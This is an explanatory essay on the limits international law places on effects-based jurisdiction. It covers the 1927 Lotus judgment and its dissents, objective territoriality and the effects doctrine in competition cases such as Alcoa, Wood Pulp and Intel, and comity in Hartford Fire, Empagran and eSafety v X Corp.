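# International law limits on effects-based jurisdiction: Lotus, objective territoriality and comity

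## Kinds of jurisdiction and the Lotus judgment

Effects-based jurisdiction is a state's claim to apply its own law to something done abroad because the results reach its territory. Public international law, which governs relations between states, limits such claims, but no general treaty sets out the limits. Lawyers infer them from custom (what states generally do out of a sense of legal right or duty) and from a small number of court decisions. The most famous decision is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), had to decide whether Turkey could try a French ship's officer for a collision on the high seas.

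"Jurisdiction" covers several powers. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make its law apply to persons, property or conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is its authority to subject persons or disputes to its courts, and enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to compel compliance or punish breach. Suppose a dairy in one country posts cheese to customers in another. The customers' country may extend its labelling law to foreign dairies (prescription). Its courts may hear a claim from someone made ill by the cheese (adjudication), and its customs officers may seize the next parcel at the border (enforcement). But its inspectors may not go to the dairy and shut it down unless the dairy's own government agrees.

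International law is strictest about enforcement abroad. Guillaume (2002), in *Separate Opinion of President Guillaume*, wrote that territorial sovereignty admitted no exception for coercive action, but that a state could in some cases legislate for offences committed abroad and try them. The Japanese international lawyer Kentaro Wani (和仁, 2026), in *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*, the first part of a re-examination of the *Lotus* judgment, would keep the labels for kinds of jurisdiction as shorthand but stop arguing over how to classify it. A parliament or court that sat on foreign soil without permission would infringe the host's sovereignty just as a police officer acting there would, so Wani separates the question of where a state acts from that of whose conduct it tries to influence. Under either approach, a state may be entitled to make a rule about conduct abroad and still have no right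 to enforce it there.

Lawyers usually recognise five bases for prescriptive jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens on its territory. It may regulate its own nationals wherever they are. It may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten the state itself, such as forging its currency. More controversially, it may punish foreigners for crimes abroad against its nationals, a basis called passive personality. Under the principle of universality, any state may punish a few crimes, of which piracy is the oldest, regardless of who committed them or where. Lawyers disagree about whether economic effects at home are a further basis or a stretched version of the territorial one.

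### The collision and the question

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* five or six nautical miles north of Cape Sigri, on the island of Lesbos. The *Boz-Kourt* broke in two and sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* picked up ten survivors and continued to Constantinople, arriving the next day.

On 5 August the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the officer of the watch on the *Lotus*, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him and Hassan Bey, the captain of the sunken *Boz-Kourt*. The victims' families had complained, and the public prosecutor charged both men with manslaughter. Demons objected that a Turkish court had no jurisdiction over him. The Criminal Court of Stamboul overruled the objection and on 15 September sentenced him to eighty days' imprisonment and a fine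 of twenty-two pounds. Hassan Bey received a slightly heavier penalty. The prosecutor appealed, which suspended the sentence. After repeated French protests, the two governments agreed to take the matter to The Hague.

Turkey had particular reason to care about the principle because the peace treaty signed at Lausanne in 1923 had just abolished the Capitulations, privileges under which foreigners in Turkey largely answered to their own consular courts. A convention signed the same day left questions of jurisdiction between Turkey and the other parties to "the principles of international law". France and Turkey therefore asked the Court whether Turkey had acted in conflict with those principles by prosecuting Demons and, if so, which ones.

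France argued that Turkey had to point to a title to jurisdiction recognised by international law. Turkey replied that it could act as long as no principle of international law prohibited it. Neither side had much directly relevant practice to cite, so it mattered a lot which of them had to find a rule.

### How the Court reasoned

The Permanent Court of International Justice agreed with Turkey that the question was whether Turkey had violated any principle of international law, not whether any principle authorised it to act. This was partly because the two governments had worded their question that way. The Court also reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own will, as expressed in treaties and accepted usage, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Lawyers derive the Lotus principle from this sentence and the passage that follows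 it. On this reading, states may do whatever no rule of international law forbids.

The Court then stated that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a permissive rule allows it. It later applied this prohibition to ships at sea. If a warship near a collision sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to investigate or take evidence, the Court said, that would undoubtedly break international law. Turkey, by contrast, had arrested Demons in a Turkish port and tried him in a Turkish court.

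The Court applied the opposite presumption when a state exercises jurisdiction within its own territory over acts abroad. It held that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion", limited only by specific prohibitive rules. It reasoned that states had adopted a great variety of rules on the reach of their laws without objection from other states, and that much judicial work would come to a halt if courts had to cite a universally accepted permissive rule before hearing any case with a foreign element.

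Wani points out that writers often quote this passage without its middle sentence. In that sentence, the Court accepted that international law *could* generally prohibit states from extending their jurisdiction abroad, with exceptions for particular cases, and said only that it did not do so at present. Wani infers that the default differs from field to field and has to be found in treaties and custom. For example, the use of force is prohibited with listed exceptions, while weapons are permitted unless their particular kind is banned. If Wani is right, the Court was describing the law of jurisdiction as it stood in 1927, and a change in state practice could change the default without the judgment being overruled.

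France then argued for three prohibitions. The first was that a state may not try a foreigner for an act abroad merely because the victim was its national. The Court declined to rule on this because it found that the offence was also linked to Turkey by its effects on a Turkish ship. Courts in many countries, including France, treated an offence as committed at home if "one of the constituent elements of the offence, and more especially its effects", had taken place there, and the Court knew of no government that had protested. This principle, known as objective territoriality, covered Demons because the Court treated a ship on the high seas as if it were territory of its flag state.

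France also objected that manslaughter by negligence cannot be located where the victim dies, because the negligent officer intends no effect there. The Court observed that the law punishes manslaughter precisely for its effects, but it left the point to Turkish criminal law. It held only that no rule of international law obliged states to adopt France's reading of the offence. The *Lotus* judgment therefore does not make intent directed at the territory a condition of objective territoriality.

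France's second argument for a prohibition was that the flag state has exclusive authority over everything that happens aboard its ships at sea. The Court answered that a ship is treated like the flag state's territory, with no greater protection from other states' jurisdiction. If a person in one country fires a shot that kills someone in another, the second country can prosecute, and the same must hold between ships flying different flags.

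France's third argument was that criminal trials for collisions were rare outside the flag state, from which it inferred a tacit custom. The Court replied that this rarity showed only that states had often abstained from prosecuting, and that such abstention becomes custom only if states abstain because they believe they have a duty to. In two earlier cases, Italian and Belgian courts had tried foreign captains after collisions without protest from France or Germany, which suggested that states did not believe they had such a duty.

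France and Turkey could each prosecute the incident as a whole, because the negligence began on the *Lotus*, its effects occurred on the *Boz-Kourt*, and the offence required both. The judgment did not give Turkey a better right than France or establish which of them should give way.

### Six votes to six

At the Permanent Court of International Justice, twelve judges heard *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), including Feïzi-Daïm Bey, whom Turkey had appointed for the case. They split six to six, and President Max Huber's casting vote decided the outcome.

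The American judge John Bassett Moore was one of the six dissenters, though some summaries place him in the majority. The confusion is understandable because Moore agreed that no rule reserved collision cases to the flag state, which he noted made a majority of seven to five on that question. He dissented solely because of Article 6 of the Turkish Penal Code, which allowed Turkey to punish foreigners found on its soil for offences abroad against Turks, and on which Turkey had apparently based the prosecution. The other six judges in that majority thought Turkey's choice of statute was a domestic matter, but Moore thought the article contrary to international law. He wrote that if every traveller carried the protection of his own criminal law with him, an inhabitant of a great commercial city might in an hour unknowingly fall under several foreign codes. On collisions, Moore reasoned separately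 that an offender is constructively present where his act takes effect. The seven votes therefore support jurisdiction over the collision, but it would be a stretch to read all seven as endorsing the famous passage on the freedom of states.

The former President, Loder, wrote the sharpest reply to that passage. He paraphrased Turkey's position as the view that every door is open to a state unless a treaty or settled custom has closed it. He thought this contrary to the spirit of international law, which rests on general consensus. In his view, because states are independent and equal, the criminal law of one cannot bind a foreigner in the territory of another. He accepted exceptions for a state's own nationals and for attacks on its security or credit, but a state relying on an exception had to show that other states had accepted it. This is a strong objection. The majority derived Turkey's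 freedom to legislate from its sovereignty, but France was sovereign too, so sovereignty alone cannot decide which state must point to a rule supporting its position.

Loder also denied that the offence had taken place on the Turkish ship. He argued that a crime happens where the guilty person is, and that placing it where the harm occurs is a legal fiction. He considered the fiction defensible for a shot across a frontier or a parcel bomb, where the offender means to do harm at a distance, but not for a navigator trying to avoid an accident. Weiss, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Weiss*, likewise held that sovereignty in criminal matters is founded on territory and limited by it. Lord Finlay rejected the analogy between a ship and land, writing that a ship "is a movable chattel, it is not a place".

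The majority maintained that it made no difference whether states may exercise jurisdiction unless prohibited or need permission to do so. Even if criminal law is territorial by default and every exception needs permission, it reasoned, that default is itself a restriction on states, so one must first prove that custom contains it and that it applies to a case like this one. Either way, one must look for a prohibition. Wani does not think this claim can be taken at face value. States other than the flag state had mostly refrained from prosecuting after collisions. If they felt no duty to refrain, there was no prohibition, but there was also no general practice of prosecuting that could establish a permission. Turkey would therefore win if it could prosecute unless prohibited, but lose if it needed permission.

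Wani is right about collisions considered on their own, but Turkey had a second argument in the widespread practice of treating an offence as committed where its effects occur. Loder admitted that if the offence had really taken place on the *Boz-Kourt*, the accusation against Turkey "at once falls to the ground". So Turkey could have won even on France's starting point, if a ship counts as territory and unintended effects count as part of the offence. Both points were contested, but neither depends on the Lotus principle, so a lawyer who rejects the principle can still accept the outcome.

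### What became of the judgment

The shipping world disliked the rule on collisions from the start. J. P. A. François, who prepared the United Nations' work on the high seas in the early 1950s, warned that it exposed seafarers to prosecution in many countries, and that a ship whose captain was in prison could not sail until a replacement arrived. Article 11 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas reversed the rule, and Article 97 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea confirmed the change. Under Article 97, only the flag state and the state of the accused person's nationality may bring criminal or disciplinary proceedings over a collision on the high seas. Only France could have prosecuted Demons under this provision, because he was a French national serving on a French ship.

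The treaties reversed the judgment's result, but not necessarily its method. The Court itself reasoned that states are free until they agree on a prohibition, and here they agreed on one. The treaties also did not change what the Court had said about offences that begin in one place and take effect in another. Csernus (2023), in *Might contain traces of Lotus*, finds that two recent decisions on ships rely heavily on *Lotus*, the *Norstar* judgment of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (2019) and the *Enrica Lexie* arbitration (2020).

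The general principle in *Lotus* has fared worse. In 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Congo's foreign minister, Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity with almost no connection to Belgium. Belgium defended its law partly by citing the *Lotus* passage. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided the case on the minister's immunity and did not rule on jurisdiction, which only individual judges addressed. In a joint separate opinion (ICJ, 2002), Judges Rosalyn Higgins, Pieter Kooijmans and Thomas Buergenthal called the passage "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations", from an era that other tendencies had significantly overtaken. They saw clear dangers in applying it to some fields of international law, but granted it a "continuing potential" for jurisdiction over international crimes. Judge Guillaume took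 a stricter view, looking for a treaty or custom that would permit Belgium to prosecute an absent foreigner and finding none.

Many lawyers now start from the opposite presumption, which the American Law Institute adopted in its *Restatement (Fourth)* of American foreign relations law (2018). The Institute is a private body whose Restatements are influential summaries of the law. Under section 407, customary law permits a state to prescribe law if it has a genuine connection to what it regulates. The usual bases of jurisdiction are examples of such a connection. On this view, customary law does not also require reasonableness.

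The *Lotus* principle still has defenders. Belgium defended it in 2002, and the joint opinion mentions "many writers" who relied on the judgment to support universal jurisdiction. In her 2002 dissent at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), Christine Van den Wyngaert, the judge Belgium had appointed, considered universal jurisdiction compatible with the *Lotus* test. The ICJ itself came close to the principle in 2010, when it was asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence accorded with international law and considered only whether any rule prohibited the declaration.

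Where a recognised basis plainly applies, the two presumptions lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers when a state legislates on something new and there is little state practice. Under the *Lotus* principle, the objecting state must prove a prohibition by showing that states generally abstain and that they do so out of a sense of legal duty. France failed to prove this in 1927. Under the genuine-connection rule, the legislating state must show its link to the matter, or it loses. The choice of presumption does not affect enforcement abroad, since even the *Lotus* majority required permission for that.

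Present-day practice does not settle which presumption is correct, because both sides can cite it. The joint opinion at the International Court of Justice found that virtually all national legislation on crimes abroad requires some link to the prosecuting state, which seems to support requiring a genuine connection. But the three judges called the practice neutral, because a state need not legislate up to the full limit of what international law allows. France's argument about collisions failed in Lotus for the same reason, since restraint proves little unless states believe they are obliged to show it. There is some evidence that they do. Guillaume cites a 1994 German genocide case in which the Federal Supreme Court held that prosecuting a foreigner for conduct abroad, with no link to Germany, would violate the principle of non-interference. The court found a link in that case because the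 accused had voluntarily lived in Germany for months and was arrested there.

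## Objective territoriality and the effects doctrine

Objective territoriality gives a state jurisdiction over an act begun abroad if one of the act's constituent elements occurs on its territory. A constituent element is something a prosecutor must prove to get a conviction. Turkey won the Lotus case on the basis of objective territoriality in 1927. Subjective territoriality, its counterpart, gives a state jurisdiction over an act that begins on its territory, even if the act ends elsewhere.

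When a gunman in country A shoots and kills a man across the border in country B, A can prosecute under subjective territoriality and B under objective territoriality, because the death, an element of murder, occurred in B. Suppose instead that the victim was also in A, and his employer in B lost a contract because of his death. B has suffered a consequence of the murder, but no part of the murder happened there. To prosecute the gunman, B would have to rely on the effects doctrine, which gives a state jurisdiction over conduct wholly abroad because of its consequences at home.

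The distinction is less firm than this example suggests, because each state defines its own offences, as the *Lotus* majority accepted. If B made it a crime to cause loss to a business in B, the lost contract would become an element of the offence, and B could describe its claim to jurisdiction as territorial.

Lawyers disagree about whether a foreign price cartel falls under objective territoriality or the effects doctrine. Suppose manufacturers from several countries meet in Geneva and agree what to charge customers in B. If the offence consists of making the agreement, they completed it in Geneva, and the higher prices in B are only a consequence. If the offence includes carrying out the agreement, part of it happens in B whenever one of them sells there at the agreed price. American and European judges have reached opposite conclusions on this question.

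### What the courts required

The effects doctrine entered competition law (the law on cartels, monopolies and mergers) through an American case about aluminium. In 1931, French, German, Swiss and British producers and a Canadian company, Aluminium Limited, set up a Swiss corporation to control their output. Under a new agreement in 1936, each producer had a quota in proportion to its shares in the corporation and paid a royalty on anything it made beyond that, at a rate that rose with the excess. The corporation divided the royalties among the members, so a producer that exceeded its quota had to pay its competitors.

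In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (*Alcoa*), Judge Learned Hand (1945) held that Limited had violated the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. The case is the source of a two-part test, which requires that the parties intended to affect imports into the United States and actually affected them. Hand adopted the second part only for the sake of argument, and it was not demanding. The trial judge had found no material effect because imports of aluminium ingot rose in 1936 and 1937. Hand answered that a rise in imports did not show that the agreement had left them unrestricted. Court papers published by the U.S. Department of Justice show that Limited had to prove that the cartel had not restricted imports, and failed to do so.

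In *Alcoa*, Judge Learned Hand called it "settled law" that any state may impose liability for conduct abroad with harmful consequences at home. This is weak authority on international law because the defendant, Aluminum Limited, had conceded the point. Hand also said that an American court could not look beyond American law, and he used the customary limits on states' powers only as a guide to what Congress had probably meant.

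In Europe, the Court of Justice avoided the question for decades. In a 1972 case about a dyestuffs cartel, it relied on what the foreign firms' subsidiaries had done inside the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. In 1984 the European Commission, which enforces European competition law, fined wood pulp producers from Finland, the United States and Canada for coordinating their prices. The Commission relied openly on effects, finding that the coordination had affected two-thirds of pulp shipments to the Community and that the effect was intended, substantial and direct. The producers replied that international law forbids a state from regulating conduct abroad merely because of its "economic repercussions".

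In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*, the European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's jurisdiction but did not adopt its reasoning. The court divided the infringement into forming the agreement and implementing it. It held that the place of implementation was decisive, because firms could otherwise escape the law by making their agreements abroad. The producers had implemented their agreement by selling to customers in the Community at coordinated prices, whether or not they used local branches. The court concluded that the territoriality principle covered the case, so it did not have to decide whether effects alone would have been enough.

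This test fits a cartel that sells into the market, but it is hard to say where firms implement an agreement *not* to sell. Producers who agreed to keep their pulp out of the Community could raise prices there just as effectively.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, went further in *Gencor Ltd v Commission*, its 1999 judgment on a proposed merger of platinum businesses with mines in South Africa. The Commission expected the merger to leave two dominant suppliers. The court held that public international law justified applying European merger rules if the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community, a standard known as the qualified effects test. The court did not have to rely on this test alone because, as the commentary *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (2014) notes, nobody disputed that both firms sold in the Community.

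The Court of Justice first accepted the test in its *Intel* judgment, according to Competition Bulletin (2017). The American chipmaker Intel had granted rebates to Lenovo, a Chinese computer manufacturer, and the Commission regarded these as an abuse of Intel's dominance. Inside Global Tech's *The European Court of Justice's Judgment in Intel* (2017) explains that jurisdiction was in doubt because Intel made and sold the chips outside Europe, for computers that Lenovo built in China. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *CJEU mandates effects-based assessment of loyalty rebates under Article 102 TFEU*, adds that probable effects are enough and that a court must look at the company's strategy as a whole. A firm therefore cannot escape jurisdiction by showing that one contract, taken alone, had little effect in Europe.

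Airlines raised the question of jurisdiction again after the Commission fined them €776 million for fixing fuel and security surcharges on air freight. They argued that they had sold almost all of their Europe-bound freight services from outside Europe, so the agreement was implemented elsewhere, and that effects alone could not establish jurisdiction. According to *Airfreight cartel* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgments, implementation and qualified effects are alternative tests, so qualified effects are enough. The law firm Macfarlanes reports in *Final boarding call* that the judges accepted an indirect chain of effects, in which higher freight prices would foreseeably raise the price of imported goods and so affect European consumers. Both Macfarlanes and Blackstone Chambers, whose barrister represented British Airways, consider this a relatively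 low threshold.

An example shows how far the tests can differ. Manufacturers abroad secretly agree to raise the price of a refrigerator motor from €100 to €120. They may sell 50,000 motors directly to buyers in the home state, or to a factory in a third country that exports finished refrigerators to the home state and passes on €15 of the €20 increase.

| What happens | *Alcoa*: intended and actual effects | *Wood Pulp*: implementation at home | *Intel* and *Airfreight*: foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects |
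|---|---|---|---|
| The makers sell 50,000 motors at home, and buyers pay €1,000,000 extra | Yes, if they meant to affect imports | Yes | Yes |
| The makers sell 50,000 motors to the foreign factory, and shoppers at home pay €750,000 extra | Yes, if they meant to affect imports | No | Probably |
| The makers sell 50 motors at home, and buyers pay €1,000 extra | Yes, if they meant to affect imports | Yes | Probably not, unless the sales belong to a larger strategy |
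| The makers agree on the price but fall out before selling anything | No, if they can prove that nothing changed | No | Possibly, since probable effects are enough |

The foreign factory is the important case because many goods now reach consumers this way. It is also the case where the effects doctrine provides a basis for jurisdiction that objective territoriality does not. All the tests concern a state's power to prescribe law, not its power to enforce that law abroad.

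### Whether practice has made the doctrine customary

Other governments did not agree in 1945 that the law was settled, and several protested for decades against American competition cases. Britain also protested to the European Commission in 1969, after the Commission fined the British company ICI over the dyestuffs cartel. Layton (2004) describes laws that gave British and Canadian ministers powers to resist such claims of jurisdiction.

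By 1988 attitudes had softened. Britain intervened in *Wood Pulp* on the Commission's side. When the Commission consulted the American authorities, they raised no objection, although many of the producers were American. Other states later brought similar cases. In 2008 Japan acted against foreign makers of marine hose, and South Africa settled a case against an American association of soda ash exporters. In 2013 China fined Korean and Taiwanese makers of LCD panels.

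This is good evidence that custom permits a state to act against a foreign cartel that substantially harms its market, especially since some of the former protesters now do so themselves. It is weaker evidence for the effects doctrine. Most of these cartels sold into the country that punished them, so a government could accept jurisdiction on territorial grounds, as the Court of Justice did in *Wood Pulp*. Britain could support the Commission in that case without accepting that effects alone were enough. Far fewer cases involve cartels that sold little or nothing into the market, and those are the ones that test the doctrine.

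In *Jurisdiction Unbound*, a study of how states regulate business across borders, Krisch (2022) finds that the effects doctrine remains contested, particularly outside competition law, where it began. The American Society of Comparative Law's *Extraterritoriality in Comparative Perspective* (2025) describes extraterritorial rules that protect local markets as pervasive, but the debate about their place in international law as unresolved.

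Even widespread protests can be hard to interpret. When the EU made foreign airlines pay for the emissions of flights to and from Europe, more than twenty states objected, including Russia, China, India and the United States. Krisch finds few clear legal arguments in their declarations, most of which called for a solution through the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. The Court of Justice had also upheld the scheme mainly because the aircraft landed at EU airports, and only its advocate general had emphasised the effects of emissions. The protests therefore do not establish a rule against effects jurisdiction, but they do show that practice in competition law cannot simply be carried over to other fields.

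### The case against the doctrine

In a linked economy, almost any large business decision has some effect almost everywhere. Parrish (2008), in *The Effects Test*, argues that the test has therefore failed to place meaningful limits on legislation. He says it has caused confusion and inconsistency and greatly increased the number of laws that apply abroad. He wants courts to return to territorial limits.

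The usual answer is that the effects must pass a threshold. F. A. Mann, whose 1964 lectures are still a standard reference on jurisdiction, proposed a similar test for jurisdiction generally. As Krisch recounts, Mann doubted that territory was still an adequate guide in "a shrinking world". He would have asked instead whether a state's contact with the facts was close, substantial, direct and weighty enough to justify legislating. A requirement of immediate and substantial effects excludes a lot, including the employer's lost contract in the murder example. But it became easier to meet once the Court of Justice accepted probable effects that reach consumers through import prices.

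Such a threshold also does not limit the number of states with a claim. A worldwide cartel may have substantial effects in fifty countries, and all fifty can apply their laws to it. Robert Jennings in 1957 and Mann in 1964 discussed ways of ranking competing claims, but Krisch reports that most observers now find little sign of such ranking in state practice. Pointing to the threshold therefore rebuts the charge that the doctrine has no limits, but not the charge that it leaves firms under many laws at once.

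Parrish's remedy has the same weakness, because going back to territory would restrain states only if they also agreed on how much has to happen there. Krisch examined five areas of business regulation and found that states relied on the effects doctrine less than one might expect, because they could stretch territoriality instead. American prosecutors charged officials of FIFA, world football's governing body, over bribes arranged largely in Switzerland and elsewhere, and most of the defendants were from the Caribbean and Latin America. Some payments had passed through American banks, and some participants had travelled through New York airports with cheques for the bribes. Neither Switzerland nor the defendants' own countries seem to have protested. A court that insisted on a territorial link would have found one here, though a much weaker one than a substantial rise in prices.

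Parrish also calls extraterritorial laws inherently undemocratic because the people they bind had no vote on them. The reply is that a state has a right to protect its own market. Its consumers did not vote for a foreign cartel's prices either, and if their parliament cannot act, nobody they elected can. A foreign firm that chooses to sell there is in much the same position as a tourist, who has to obey the local speed limit without having voted for it.

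I think most lawyers would find this convincing for firms that sell into the market, and it also supports some rules that extend beyond the border.

Joanne Scott's *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014) uses the term "territorial extension" for a rule triggered by something on the state's territory, such as a sale or a landing, but under which officials also consider conduct abroad. The motor makers in the example sold nothing in the home state, so the state cannot justify applying its law to them on the ground that they consented by entering its market. It can rely only on the harm to its consumers.

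The reply is even weaker when the rule covers more than harm to the market. The EU's airline scheme counted emissions from whole flights, including the parts outside European airspace. Cedric Ryngaert's *Whither Territoriality* (2014) similarly describes the EU's reliance on territory as nominal when the EU sets conditions for foreign goods and services. An airline can decide whether to fly to Europe, but the scheme may also override a climate policy preferred by voters in the airline's home country, who made no such choice. Krisch argues that consultation does not solve this problem, because the regulating state can listen to foreign governments and then do as it likes. He would prefer joint decisions on both the standards and their application, but concedes that the necessary institutions are unlikely to thrive at present.

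States with large markets gain most from the effects doctrine. A firm may be ruined if the United States or the EU shuts it out, but it could often ignore the same threat from a small country. Krisch finds that these two powers are by far the most active in regulating abroad. He also finds that powerful states can make broad claims because they seldom have to fear similar claims in return, a result he calls oligarchical.

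Defenders answer that international organisations are often too weak to regulate multinational companies, so nobody would regulate them if jurisdictions with large markets did not. Scott finds that the EU uses its market to encourage action elsewhere on objectives that states have already agreed internationally. Some weaker states welcome this. When UN negotiators discussed a treaty on business and human rights, almost all the governments of the global South that commented were rather positive about a broad jurisdiction clause. The objections in the name of national sovereignty came from business groups.

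That answer works where states share a standard but lack the means to enforce it, but not where they disagree about the standard itself, because the jurisdiction with the larger market then gets its way. Still, unequal benefits do not make the doctrine unlawful, since international law gives states equal rights to regulate but does not give them equal markets. In the airline dispute, the EU eventually suspended the contested rules and pressed for a solution through the International Civil Aviation Organization, but Krisch notes that it did so only for pragmatic reasons.

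## Comity and blocking statutes

Comity is the restraint or deference a state shows to another state's laws and interests, usually without regarding it as a legal duty. It matters for effects-based jurisdiction because many states may have a valid claim to regulate the same cartel. Courts that hold back can avoid clashes that the rules on jurisdiction permit. If they do not, other states may respond with blocking statutes, which forbid or penalise compliance with a foreign measure or deny the measure domestic effect.

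American courts still quote the definition of comity in *Hilton v. Guyot*, an 1895 Supreme Court case. The liquidator of a Paris glove maker had asked a federal court in New York to enforce the glove maker's French judgment for a debt against a New York firm, which had moved its assets out of France and not paid. Justice Horace Gray wrote that comity was "neither a matter of absolute obligation" nor "of mere courtesy and good will", but the recognition that one nation gives on its territory to another's legislative, executive or judicial acts. The Court refused to treat the French judgment as conclusive because French courts would have re-examined an American one. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2025) post on the case, Gray left it unclear whether comity binds courts and, if so, whether under international or domestic law. His definition also mentions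 only recognition, though courts now quote it in cases about restraint.

A court can show restraint by interpreting a statute narrowly, so that general words do not reach conduct abroad. It can also decline a case that a foreign court could hear, or hear the case but limit the remedy, for example by confining an injunction to its own country. American judges agree least about declining cases. Silberman (2025) describes a continuing controversy over whether they have any general power to dismiss a case out of comity. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on International Comity* reports that one federal appeals court has recognised a power to dismiss based on the interests of the governments involved, while another has rejected such a power.

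### Is restraint a legal duty?

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) accepted, in section 402, jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, substantial effects at home. Section 403 limited this by stating, as a rule of customary international law, that a state may not exercise jurisdiction unreasonably, even when it has a recognised basis. Courts had to decide what was reasonable case by case, using a list of eight factors that included where the activity took place, how much the regulation mattered to each state, and how likely their rules were to conflict. The list closely resembled one that a federal appeals court had drawn up in *Timberlane* (1976) as a matter of comity.

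The State Department's Legal Adviser was among those who disputed that international law required the exercise of jurisdiction to be reasonable, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* post on *Hartford Fire*. The *Restatement (Fourth)* (2018) dropped the requirement because state practice did not support it. Section 405 instead treats reasonableness as a principle American courts use to interpret American statutes.

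The change affects whether another state has a legal claim when a United States law is unreasonable. Under section 403, such a law would breach international law, and the United States would be responsible to the other state. Under section 405, a judge avoids unreasonable readings of an ambiguous statute, but Congress can override the judge by writing clearly. The other state can object diplomatically but has no legal claim, as long as the United States has a genuine connection to what it regulates.

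Dodge (2015), in *International Comity in American Law*, argues that comity is not custom, because custom requires states to follow a rule from a sense of legal obligation, and they cannot do so if they regard the rule as discretionary. Dodge, who helped to write the *Restatement (Fourth)*, is right about the definition, but it does not establish whether states regard reasonableness as discretionary. At least two governments did not. In *Hartford Fire*, Britain told the Supreme Court that international law required judges to balance all the factors. Canada also relied on international law, but argued that the territorial state always prevails in a conflict and that judges should not balance anything. Because the two governments disagreed about what the duty was, their arguments are poor evidence of a general custom. Dodge accepts that comity could still become law if enough states come to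 treat it as binding.

### Comity in three cases

In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen American states sued over an alleged agreement among insurers and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. The states said that London reinsurers had agreed to refuse cover for certain environmental insurance policies in the United States, and that this drove those policies off the market. The reinsurers replied that their coordination was lawful in Britain.

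The Supreme Court let the claims proceed by five votes to four. Justice David Souter did not decide whether comity could ever justify declining such a case, because he saw no "true conflict" between the two countries' laws. British law allowed the reinsurers to coordinate but did not require it, so they could obey both laws by not coordinating. On this reasoning, the laws would have conflicted only if British law had required the coordination that American law prohibited.

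This test leaves very little room for comity. Britain comprehensively regulated the London reinsurance market, and the reinsurers said that their conduct was consistent with its rules. But such regulation carries no weight under the test unless it requires what American law forbids. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, applied section 403 as a statement of customary law. He stressed that the activity took place mainly in Britain and that the defendants were British. He called Britain's interest "heavy" and the American one "slight", since Congress had exempted much of the insurance business from competition law.

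Comity had more effect in the US Supreme Court's *F. Hoffman-La Roche Ltd. et al. v. Empagran S. A. et al* (2004), which arose from a worldwide cartel of mostly European vitamin makers. Buyers from Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine sued in the United States over vitamins they had bought elsewhere. A 1982 American statute excludes most foreign commerce from the Sherman Act, with an exception for conduct whose effect on American commerce "gives rise to a claim". The foreign buyers argued that the exception covered their claims too because the cartel had given *American* buyers a claim. The Court rejected this reading for buyers whose losses were independent of any harm in the United States.

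Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that courts should read ambiguous statutes to avoid interfering unreasonably with other nations' authority. He accepted such interference when the United States was protecting its own market, but asked why American law should replace decisions by Canada, Britain or Japan about how to protect their own customers. He refused to weigh interests case by case, an approach he thought "too complex to prove workable".

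The legal scholar Ralf Michaels points out that the buyers who sued in *Empagran* were not from Canada, Britain or Japan. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) post on the case recounts that they came from countries without effective remedies against cartels, while all the governments that filed briefs were from developed countries. Michaels concludes that the ruling protected rich countries' companies from customers they had overcharged in poorer ones. His objection to the court's restraint is serious as it applies to these buyers. But they wanted to represent buyers outside the United States generally, so a ruling in their favour would also have let American courts award damages for sales in countries with working competition laws.

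An Australian judge faced a similar question about the internet. On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon near Sydney, and a video of it spread online. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online harm, ordered X Corp, which owns the social network X, to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing the video. X Corp blocked the posts for users with Australian internet addresses. The Commissioner wanted them removed worldwide, because Australians could get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be elsewhere.

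In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett accepted most of the Commissioner's premises, including that the statute applied to acts abroad and aimed to make the video inaccessible to everyone physically in Australia, even those using virtual private networks. But he held that a "reasonable" step did not include deciding what people in every other country could see. He wrote that, under the comity of nations, what X shows its users in a given country is ordinarily that country's concern. Parliament would have had to express clearly an intention to confer the wider power.

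Kennett added that he would have refused the injunction even if he had read the Act differently. The injunction would have affected millions of people with no connection to Australia, and both sides' experts agreed that an American court would not enforce it. Comity therefore limited both his reading of the Act and the remedy he would grant. The ruling concerned only a temporary injunction, so it did not finally settle what the Act allows.

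X would probably have lost this argument under the *Hartford Fire* test, because removing the posts worldwide would not have broken any American law. Kennett was more concerned with who should decide what foreigners may see than with whether X could obey two sets of rules at once.

### Can judges weigh foreign interests?

Critics of balancing say that a judge employed by one state cannot neutrally weigh its interests against another's. *Hartford Fire* is good evidence for this view. The trial judge and the appeals court applied the same *Timberlane* factors, but the trial judge dismissed the claims and the appeals court reinstated them. Scalia then quoted the part of section 403 about where the activity takes place, but left out the words about substantial, direct and foreseeable effects at home, which favoured the American side. Either side can quote the factors selectively, and a national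 judge may not notice which side the selection favours.

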